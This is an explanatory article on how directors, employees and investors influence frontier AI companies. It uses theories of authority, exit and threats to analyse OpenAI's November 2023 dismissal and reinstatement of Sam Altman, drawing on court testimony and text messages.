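# Boards, employees and investors as levers over frontier AI decisions

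## Who can change a frontier AI company's decisions, and how?

Frontier developers are companies that train some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments regulate them and customers pay them, but directors, employees and investors can influence their decisions from inside. Each group has some leverage, meaning it can change a decision by giving or withholding something the decision-maker needs. How much leverage they have is disputed, and the leading test case is still November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back within five days.

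Five kinds of decision are at stake. A company decides whether to start a training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new model. It decides whether to release the finished model, and to whom. It accepts or declines military contracts. It sets a model's values by writing down how the model should behave and then training it to behave that way. Its board chooses the chief executive, who has a large say in the other four.

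Few of these decisions are made at a single moment. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. By the time a release reaches the board, the company has spent the money and perhaps promised the product. The paper also argues that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop are held by different people, with nothing connecting them. It proposes reforms and does not survey how the companies work, but it offers a useful test, which is to ask who can stop a training run or a release rather than only recommend stopping it.

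Some writers on the long-term future think it matters enormously who controls frontier AI companies' decisions, because they worry about lock-in, a state in which some feature of the future, such as who holds power or which values guide AI, becomes very hard to reverse. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of the group Formation Research, considers lock-in lasting centuries, millennia or longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill guesses that the expected variance in the future's value, meaning how much better or worse it could still turn out, will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes one route to lock-in, in which people become able to pass on their values unchanged between generations, or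 to edit their own beliefs so that they never change their minds. On this view, whoever sets the values of widely used AI models may be making a lasting choice. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a sceptical reply to an earlier version of the case on the blog Overcoming Bias, doubts that one AI system will suddenly race ahead of everything else, and adds that even a power that ruled Earth for ages would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. The reply depends on the first objection, since a billion years of the wrong values would be bad enough.

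### What directors, employees and investors hold

The board has formal authority, meaning the legal right to decide. It appoints and dismisses the chief executive, and it must approve large steps such as a merger or an issue of new shares. Directors hold this authority as a body, so a single director who loses a vote can do little except object or resign.

The right comes with duties of care and loyalty to the company under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies register. A director must inform herself before deciding and put the company's interests ahead of her own. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made in good faith after looking into it, so boards still have wide discretion. In an ordinary company, the company's interests are ultimately those of its shareholders.

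A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. In Delaware, they must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Only shareholders, not the people affected, can sue if directors balance these interests badly, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The form therefore gives directors a legal defence if they want to turn down profit, but puts very little pressure on them to do so.

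A nonprofit can control an AI company by holding the right to choose the company's directors, even if it receives little or none of the profits. A nonprofit has no owners, and the company's investors cannot vote out the nonprofit's board. The board's duties are to a charitable purpose, and normally a state attorney general can sue to enforce them. Investors can still stop funding the company, however, and the nonprofit may not have enough money to replace their funding.

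Employees can withhold their work and know-how by leaving or by refusing a task, alone or together. They can also take what they know to the directors or the press, as far as contracts and the law allow. But leaving can cost them money. Much of their pay often comes as equity, a stake in the company that usually vests in instalments, commonly over four years, and employees who leave forfeit whatever has not yet vested. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Staff may have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which investors buy employees' shares (or units, the equivalent in a firm that is not a corporation). A pending tender offer gives every employee a reason to want the company to stay intact until the sale closes. Anyone who can cancel the sale or decide who takes part also has leverage over the staff.

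Investors supply AI companies with cash and often computing power, since some of the biggest backers are chip and cloud companies. They can withhold the next instalment, but money they have already invested gives them leverage only through rights they negotiated when they invested it. One of these is the approval right, a contractual right to block specified decisions, such as a sale of the company, without holding a board seat. Voting shares are another, but founders can leave outside shareholders with almost no control by issuing dual-class shares, which give some holders many more votes than their economic stake. For example, if the founders own 10 of every 100 shares and their shares carry ten votes each instead of one, they can outvote all the other shareholders combined by 100 to 90.

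### Formal and real authority

None of these rights guarantees its holder control over decisions. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call effective control over decisions "real authority" and show how it can pass to someone with no legal right to it. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp proposals from the divisions below them.

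In their model a principal has the right to choose among several projects, and an agent looks into them for her. A board and its management are one of the pairs they have in mind. The projects look identical at the start and at least one of them would be a disaster. The principal learns which is which with probability *E*, the agent with probability *e*, and each can raise the odds by working harder at it. If the principal learns the facts, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, and the agent does, her best course is to approve what he recommends: a blind choice might be the disaster, whereas his favourite is worth something to her on average. Her expected payoff is

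*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*)

Here *B* is the value to her of her preferred option, *α* is the fraction of that value she can expect from his, and *g*(*E*) is the burden on her of investigating. The first term covers the cases in which she really decides, and the second those in which he does. Suppose, for illustration, that a board learns enough to decide 20% of the questions before it, and the chief executive 90%. The board's choice then prevails 20% of the time and the chief executive's 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the other 8%, neither knows enough to act.

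The board in this example may investigate little without being lazy or captured. The principal's optimal effort is the point at which the marginal cost of investigating equals (1 − *αe*)*B*, so she gains less from investigating the more she trusts the agent and the better informed he is. She also has a reason to investigate less than she could, because an agent who expects her to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects.

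Several other factors shift real authority from a principal to her agent. An overloaded principal learns less about each matter. She checks urgent decisions only briefly, or not at all if she trusts the agent enough. When several owners split the returns, each has an incentive to leave the investigating to the others. An agent who answers to several superiors with different aims may be able to play them off against each other. Aghion and Tirole also find that an agent whose aims differ enough from his superior's will keep information from her, because a well-informed superior can overrule him. Many of these factors seem to apply to outside directors who meet a few times a year to oversee a fast-moving technical company.

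One variant of the model resembles the dismissal of a chief executive. The principal lets the agent act but keeps the right to intervene afterwards. She intervenes only if she discovers that his choice is doing more damage than intervening would. So if dismissing a chief executive would cost a company billions, the right to dismiss him protects the company only against mistakes that would do at least that much damage.

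This is all theory, and Aghion and Tirole concede that systematic evidence is hard to find. Counting how often superiors overrule subordinates is an unreliable measure of power, because subordinates tend not to propose what they expect to be rejected. A board that has never said no might be powerless, or it might be so powerful that nobody proposes anything it would reject.

In the basic model, the agent also never wants to quit, because every project that an informed principal would pick leaves him no worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that resignation would enter the model naturally if the principal's choices could really hurt the agent. They also cite an older definition by Herbert Simon, under which a boss has authority only while the worker accepts it, and the worker accepts it only within a certain "area of acceptance". Real authority therefore requires compliance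 as well as information. A board could be fully informed and within its legal rights, and still find that nobody will work under its decision.

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of what people do when they dislike an organisation's direction. Hirschman described two responses, leaving (exit) and staying to object (voice). Economists had mostly studied exit and political scientists voice, and he wanted to know how each affects the other.

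Leaving and complaining work together up to a point, because a complaint carries more weight when it comes from someone who could leave. But if leaving is very easy, few people bother to complain. Those who care most about quality also tend to leave first, and they would have been the most effective complainers. Hirschman had seen this on the Nigerian railways, where the most demanding shippers switched to trucks. The state covered the railway's losses, so the managers felt little pressure from departures or complaints. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives complaints time to work.

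Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit (leaving an organisation) and voice (speaking up to change it) as moves in a game between members and leaders. Exit causes losses, which leaders can prevent by choosing a different policy. Voice involves losses too, but it gets members a share of what both sides save when nobody leaves. A resignation is therefore often the result of failed bargaining. A researcher with doubts about safety may be replaced by someone with fewer doubts if she resigns, but staying means helping to build what she objects to.

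*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) explains why some people's exit matters far more than others'. A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants what A provides and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Because power depends on the relationship, the same engineer may be irreplaceable at one company and ordinary at the next. Emerson adds that a group's most valued members are the most likely to leave, because other groups want them too, and that groups keep them by giving them status or money. AI companies do this with large equity grants. People with little power individually can also form a coalition and deal with the stronger party as a single actor, as in Emerson's example of organised labour.

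### When a threat works

Much of this leverage takes the form of a threat, stated or implied. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, reduces a threat to two choices. The target can comply or resist, and the threatener can punish or let it go. A threat is credible if the target believes the threatener will carry it out, but punishing usually harms the threatener too, which gives the target a reason to doubt it.

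A simple condition captures this. Let *C* be the cost to the target of giving in. Let *L* be the loss if it resists and the threatener follows through, and *p* the chance, in the target's eyes, that he does. Resisting then costs *p* × *L* on average, and the threat works when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose delaying a release would cost a company $200 million and losing the team that objects would cost it $1 billion. The team's threat to quit works if management thinks the chance of them leaving is above 20%. If the company could recover half the loss by hiring, the loss would drop to $500 million and the chance would have to exceed 40%.

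The condition assumes that the target cares only about average outcomes and expects the matter to end once it gives in. If management expects the next group to try the same thing, it will add the precedent to *C*. The same walkout can also have a different *L* for a chief executive thinking of his own job than for directors thinking of the company's purpose. The quantities are the target's own estimates, and Ellsberg concludes from this that successful blackmail is an art beyond the reach of logic.

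Every term depends on outside options, meaning what a party gets if it walks away from the present arrangement. Employees with good offers from a rival lose little by leaving, so *p* is high; unvested equity or a coming tender offer lowers it. *L* is lower if the company can hire equally good people next month, or if AI systems come to do most of the research, because a walkout would then hurt it less. *C*, what the company loses by giving in, depends on competitors. It is higher for any delay when a rival is about to release a similar model.

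Employees have more leverage when they threaten to leave together. A company can replace one researcher, and perhaps ten, but if half the research staff leave there may be nobody left who can train the replacements, so *L* grows faster than the number who leave. The problem is *p*, because each person's willingness to go depends on how many others she expects to go with her. A single employer offering to hire everybody would remove most of that doubt. Ellsberg lists other ways to make a threat believable, including binding oneself irrevocably and putting up a forfeit. An employee who publicly promises to resign is doing something like the second, since she will lose face if she stays.

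For investors, *L* is largest when the company is short of cash and nobody else will fund it, and close to zero when others are eager to invest. But an investor with a large stake would damage its own holding by withholding money, and the chief executive knows that, so the biggest backer may have the least believable threat to stop funding. Directors who threaten to dismiss a chief executive face a similar problem. If another company would immediately hire him and anyone who wanted to follow him, he would lose little by being dismissed, while the directors could lose a great deal.

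## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday night he had agreed to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Early press coverage relied heavily on anonymous insiders, many of whom had a stake in the outcome. Much better evidence came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who left its board in 2018, accused the company and Altman of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Most of the main participants testified under oath in 2025 or 2026, and the court released many of their emails and text messages.

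This evidence also has weaknesses. Witnesses were recalling a chaotic week about two years later, and some had quarrelled with Altman or owned a lot of OpenAI shares. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that they are a partial record, selected to support Musk's claims. The text messages are probably the most reliable part, since people wrote them during the crisis and not for a court.

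### A board of six

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the companies that built and sold OpenAI's models. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had committed about $13 billion. Some major decisions needed its approval, but it had no seat on the board. Under the bylaws, a majority of the directors could remove any other director by signing a document, without warning or a meeting.

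The board had nine members at the start of the year. Then the investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left for separate reasons. Of the six who remained, three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at a policy institute in Washington; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

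After the departures cut the board from nine members to six, Sutskever needed only the three outside directors to remove Altman, rather than four allies. In his October 2025 deposition, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He wouldn't call it planning, because it hadn't been feasible until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The opportunity might not have lasted, because two new directors loyal to Altman would have made the board eight, and four votes would no longer have been a majority.

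The directors had been trying to fill the empty board seats for months. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, published excerpts from the depositions in which Toner described the deadlock. The board had considered four AI safety researchers: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. By Toner's account, Altman stalled and generally proposed people from commercial startups instead. A New York Times article that Willison (2023) summarised during the crisis also described more than a year of fighting, including over who should replace departed members.

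Existing board seats were also in dispute. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, because Quora's product Poe used language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner testified that the directors had already agreed to disqualify someone only for close involvement with a company training rival frontier models. She suspected that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. She also recalled that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to a political campaign by Hurd, whom he expected to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea after she, McCauley and D'Angelo objected.

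Toner's seat on the board came into question in October, after she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed her departure with Altman and at one point supported it. A few weeks later, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

### The memo and the vote

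Toner traced Altman's dismissal to a conversation Sutskever started. She testified that Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, according to the courtroom notes in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). After further discussions, the outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo.

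Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman, on its first page, of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman. When asked what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "termination".

Accounts differ on the memo's length and on how long Sutskever spent collecting evidence. Sutskever confirmed under oath that the document in evidence was 52 pages long. In April 2026, The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages that he and others had compiled, which may include other material. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he collected evidence for about a year, but in the deposition he described a year of considering the removal, followed by a request for screenshots.

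Most of those screenshots, and perhaps all, came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever conceded that he had not checked her stories with the other people in them. He wrote, for example, that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, citing a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. In the memo he had suggested several people for the directors to interview, but he knew of no attempt to follow this up. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

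The accusations may still have been true. Murati stood by her own criticisms when she testified, though she said they were entirely about management. She had also put some of them to Altman directly in a document from September 2022, more than a year before the dismissal (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). But a large part of the directors' written case for dismissing the head of one of the world's most prominent companies came from one executive by way of another.

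Sutskever and the three outside directors deliberately kept their discussions among themselves. Sutskever sent the memo only to those directors, using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". A fuller inquiry would have meant interviewing Altman's subordinates, any of whom might have told him.

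On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told her that night, which gave her less than a day to prepare.

### Friday and Saturday

On Friday Murati phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that she had sounded as if "she had been run over by a truck". Altman heard the news at noon, California time, and OpenAI immediately posted the announcement on its website. The directors' central charge was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2023), but they gave no examples.

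They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay as president. He quit within hours, as did research director Jakub Pachocki, researcher Szymon Sidor, and Aleksander Madry, whose team evaluated potential risks from AI. Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign too.

Sutskever testified that he had expected the staff not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. According to OpenAI's published summary of a law firm's later review, the board had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not anticipated that it would destabilise the company.

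After the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembers it, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but was sure that these were not such circumstances. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that December that the goal of the dismissal had been to strengthen OpenAI and make it "more able to achieve its mission", as Fortune (2023) reported, and she accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back.

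Over the same weekend, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever recalled that the proposal came on Saturday or possibly Sunday. He also recalled a call on which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one colleague were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately.

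It is unclear who first proposed the merger, and neither Sutskever nor Toner has identified who made the first approach. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* says Sutskever named Toner as the person who suggested it, but that goes further than his testimony. He said he did not know whether she had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her, and he remembered her as the most supportive of the directors. Toner publicly replied that this was false, writing that she had not made the call happen and that she disagreed that the directors other than Sutskever had supported a merger.

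Meanwhile Microsoft was preparing an alternative employer. Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning to ask if he could talk, and then wrote, "I have one idea." That evening he forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, and Altman answered "kk". Smith's team had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then put money into the company and "support Sam in whatever way is needed".

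### Sunday

The directors had not ruled out Altman's return. Reporters heard on Saturday that they had agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, and then that they had missed a deadline to do so. Altman's messages fit this. He and Murati exchanged 78 texts between Sunday evening and Monday morning, and in one he asked why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree to some arrangement, but that he and Nadella had rejected it and told D'Angelo they needed to start on a "plan b". At another point he offered to walk away if that would help.

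Murati was now working against Altman's dismissal, which had made her interim chief executive. She had even rehired him, and told him that D'Angelo knew. The directors wanted someone else in charge by that night and chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Murati described Shear to Altman as "rando twitch guy". The directors also issued a statement, which Murati refused to sign, standing by the dismissal and saying that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

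Murati testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy process or been transparent about the dismissal. Toner in turn blamed Murati. She said Murati's complaints had added significantly to the directors' own concerns, but that after the dismissal Murati was "remarkably passive" and showed no interest in telling her team about her part in it. Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could make its decision look legitimate. Toner thought that depended largely on Murati herself, who was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize how much her own stance would affect the outcome.

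That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. Microsoft soon extended the offer to every OpenAI employee, which it estimated would cost roughly $25 billion. Nadella said in his deposition that this was "definitely not my preferred thing". He had feared that everyone would leave for Microsoft's competitors.

### The staff letter

On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter calling on the directors to resign and bring Altman back. They threatened to quit and join him and Brockman at the new Microsoft subsidiary. They wrote that the way the directors had removed the two men had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company". They also complained that the board had replaced Murati, the letter's first signatory, "against the best interests of the company".

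Altman knew about the letter in advance. In his long exchange of texts with Murati, he asked her whether it was time to send it. She told him that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi". This was her interpretation of the directors' views, and she was trying to get him reinstated at the time.

Reports on Monday put the number of signatures at about 650, and more people signed later. The best final figure is 745 of about 770 employees, or 97%. Field gives "more than 750" and Good Morning America gives "nearly all 800 employees", which look like less precise versions of the same count.

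People signed for different reasons. According to a news report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, then an OpenAI employee, told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about AI safety. Others may have been thinking of their money, since the crisis had put at risk a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The 745 signatures therefore do not show that all the signatories believed Altman had been candid with his board. Few of them could have known whether he had been, because the directors had not published their evidence.

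Sutskever, one of the directors, signed the letter on Monday and publicly regretted his "participation in the board's actions". According to Reuters, he said at the trial that he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and had not known at first about Microsoft's plan to take in Altman and the staff. He said he changed his mind "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." He denied having worried about his equity, although his vested shares were worth about $4 billion, judging by a text from Lightcap.

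Early that morning Murati texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". Scott asked whether it was for real this time. "It seems so," she wrote, and told him about Sutskever's signature. But Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still three of the four remaining directors, and they could legally have kept Shear in place and let the staff leave.

### Choosing the new directors

They negotiated instead, and by Tuesday 21 November the talks had turned to who would replace them. Shear was speaking to the remaining directors, while Altman consulted Nadella, Scott and Smith by text. The court first released these texts with most candidates' names blacked out, then restored many of the names when Nadella testified in May 2026.

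Altman asked whether one candidate would be acceptable, and Nadella answered "No". Scott gave a "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a games industry veteran, until Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon, where he had been on the board for 14 years. GeekWire reported that Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had objected to Greene and Gordon because of their links to Microsoft's competitors in AI. Nadella's own suggestions included Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board the following March.

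By then Altman had settled on a board of three, with Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair and the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo as the other members. Altman would return as chief executive but without a board seat. Smith disliked the choice of Summers, whom he called smart "but so mercurial" and too risky to have deciding Altman's future. Altman said he would accept it because he wanted to save the company. He asked, "can you guys live with it?", and Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

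GeekWire called this "something closer to a shadow veto", and Musk's lawyers used the thread to argue that Microsoft had great influence over a nonprofit in which it had no formal role. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had started the discussions. He also said that the board could have ignored his suggestions, and legally it could have. The thread suggests that Microsoft's influence was real but limited. Neither person Nadella objected to became a director, though one was his own colleague's idea and may never have been a serious candidate. Summers got a seat despite Smith's objection. Nobody in the thread proposed a candidate from AI safety. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had that background, he said that he didn't think safety was the problem. He had wanted directors mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

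The outgoing directors had their own doubts about the new board. McCauley testified that she had worried that Taylor might not be impartial towards Altman, who had proposed him for the board earlier that year. She recalled, without much certainty, Taylor once saying he had known Altman for a very long time.

OpenAI announced the agreement late on Tuesday. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed. Brockman returned to the company without a board seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into the events. When OpenAI confirmed the new board soon afterwards, it gave Microsoft a non-voting observer. Altman told staff that Pachocki, Madry and Sidor were back and that "we didn't lose a single employee".

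### The directors' reasons and Altman's reply

The directors explained themselves properly only later, and mostly under oath. Toner said that they had acted on a "pattern of behavior" and not on any single event. McCauley agreed with a lawyer's list of six incidents that had contributed:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told directors that a safety board, which reviewed models before release, had approved three enhancements to the model GPT-4.
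- He had not disclosed that a test of GPT-4 went ahead in India without that safety board's review.
- He had not told the directors about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He had said that the legal department did not think a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed the safety board's review.

Another of the directors' grievances concerned OpenAI's startup fund, which invested in young companies. They discovered that Altman owned it after D'Angelo heard questions about it at a dinner. Toner said Altman had not told them, even though he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

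The ChatGPT complaint has the best support. Toner learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter, and said she wasn't surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed". She and McCauley testified that they had no advance notice. Zilis, a board member at the time whom Musk's team called as a witness, said the entire board had voiced extreme concern. Altman largely accepts the facts. He described ChatGPT as a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the release.

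The evidence for the GPT-4 Turbo complaint is weaker. McCauley had seen screenshots supporting it, but Sutskever's section on it used screenshots from Murati, and he had not asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was at issue. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

Altman responds to the wider charge by saying that he did not try to deceive the board. His intent is hard to establish from this record, and it was only part of the directors' problem. A nonprofit board can do little oversight if it learns of its company's most important product from social media, whether the chief executive hid the launch or just didn't think it was worth telling the board about.

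### The law firm's review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board, Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 and announced the same day that Altman would rejoin the board.

WilmerHale concluded that the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. But it also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, had not warned key stakeholders or made a full inquiry, and had not let Altman respond to their concerns. Sutskever also said in his deposition that the process was rushed, and he thought this was because the directors were inexperienced "in board matters".

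WilmerHale's best-known finding was that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This is narrower than it may sound, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, but very little conduct would oblige it to. The firm's lawyers could have reached the same conclusion whether they thought the dismissal reasonable or foolish.

They also attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. This is hard to reconcile with McCauley's list, three items of which concern safety reviews. Perhaps the lawyers meant that the directors objected to what Altman had told them about the reviews, but did not think any particular product was dangerous. A full report could have settled the question, but OpenAI released only the summary. The New Yorker found that the investigation had produced no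 written report, which surprised many employees and executives. Altman recalled that the new directors had received the details in oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this.

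## Why did the OpenAI board lose?

On Monday 20 November, the three directors who still opposed Altman's return could outvote the rest of the board. By Tuesday night they had accepted a deal that removed two of them from the board. The four common explanations are that the staff threatened to leave, that Microsoft made the threat believable by offering them jobs, that the staff had a lot of money at stake, and that the directors bungled the dismissal. All four are true to some degree, so it is more useful to ask whether the board would still have lost without any one of them.

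### The threat and the job offer

Toner attributes much of the board's defeat to Microsoft. She testified that its offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, as Luciano-Adams reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026). She said the offer made the staff's threat to leave together much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner has some reason to prefer this explanation, since losing to one of the world's largest companies is less embarrassing than losing because of the board's own mistakes.

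Her account fits the order of events. On Saturday, with employees already talking about resigning, the directors reportedly agreed in principle to step down, but they stayed. They gave way only after Nadella had made his offer and nearly all the staff had threatened to accept it. Threats to resign were enough to make the directors negotiate, but it seems they would not have given in without another employer willing to hire everyone.

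Nadella told the court that he made the offer because employees were already planning to quit, and he did not want recruiters to lure them elsewhere. Altman's group had started to discuss founding a new company, and Nadella wanted to "hang onto the band that created all this technology", according to the courtroom notes of Field and Lopatto (2026). Atkins (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* that Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. Even if he made no such demand, his offer may have decided the outcome, because it strengthened the staff's threat to quit.

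Some people at OpenAI had other places to go. Executives at Google and Meta were calling Altman and Brockman, according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. Field reported that on Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that they did not "lose researchers to Demis [Hassabis, of Google DeepMind] or Elon [Musk]". The Microsoft offer probably mattered most to employees who were not getting such calls, because they could now leave without finding a job on their own.

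McCauley joined the board in 2018 believing that OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The structure kept Microsoft from voting directors off the board, but not from hiring the people whose work the board was supposed to oversee.

### What the staff stood to lose

OpenAI's employees held profit participation units, which entitled them to part of the company's future profits, rather than ordinary shares. The investment firm Thrive was planning a tender offer for these units at a price that valued the whole company at $86 billion, most of which did not belong to the staff. The offer could not have paid employees more than their own units were worth, and would probably have paid much less.

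The best figure for those units comes from a text that Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent to Altman and Nadella during the crisis. He wrote that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion without Sutskever, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested units. OpenAI had about 770 employees, so the average was about $32 million on the lower figure and $38 million on the higher one.

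Very few people had close to that much. Adding Sutskever alone raises the average by more than $5 million. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimated that an engineer with two years at OpenAI would have roughly $8 million of units available to sell, a quarter of the lower average. If 700 employees had held $8 million each, or $5.6 billion in total, the other 70 would have held $19.4 billion, or about $277 million each. The real distribution isn't public, but a few holdings must have been very large. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* put Brockman's stake in 2026 at around $30 billion, about 3.5% of a company then worth about $850 billion. The same percentage of $86 billion would be $3 billion, but this is only a rough guide because OpenAI has since raised money and restructured.

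The sources disagree about what the $25 billion would have paid for. Lightcap's text was about employees' equity. GeekWire says the sum would have matched employees' compensation and unvested equity, while The American Bazaar says it would have matched salaries, stock packages and "equity expectations". Lightcap's description is the better guide because he wrote it during the week itself, whereas the other two rest on Nadella's later testimony. It leaves out any unvested units Sutskever had. It also leaves out Altman, who had no units, and OpenAI's outside investors, whom Microsoft might have had to compensate to avoid a lawsuit, so neither figure is a price for OpenAI.

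Lightcap probably based his $29 billion figure for the staff's units on OpenAI's $86 billion valuation in the sale that the crisis had put in doubt. At that valuation, the staff held 29% of the company's value without Sutskever and 34% with him. Siegler compares Lightcap's figure with the $29 billion valuation of OpenAI in earlier sales of units, but that valuation is a far less plausible basis. It would make the staff's units worth as much as the entire company, even though Microsoft alone had a claim on 49% of the profits.

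The dismissal therefore threatened a sum that could be life-changing even for an employee who stood to receive well below the average. Most of the staff signed the letter on Monday, when Microsoft had publicly offered them work but had not publicly promised to make up for their units. On Tuesday, the day after Lightcap's text, Scott publicly promised that Microsoft would match the compensation of every employee who resigned. An employee who cared only about money would have signed on Monday in the hope of never having to quit, because Altman's return was the best chance of saving the tender offer. After Scott's promise, she could have left without losing much money.

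### Why 745 people signed

Employees also had reasons other than money for supporting Altman. In the podcast series *Artificial* (2024), the reporter Keach Hagey said that they found him inspiring, believed they were building one of the most important products in the history of technology, and enjoyed the work. Some supporters were former sceptics. In a thread about Altman posted three days after the settlement, the OpenAI researcher Achiam (2023) recalled that he had once been suspicious of anyone who supported commercialisation, including Altman and Brockman, and had many discussions with them about safety and governance.

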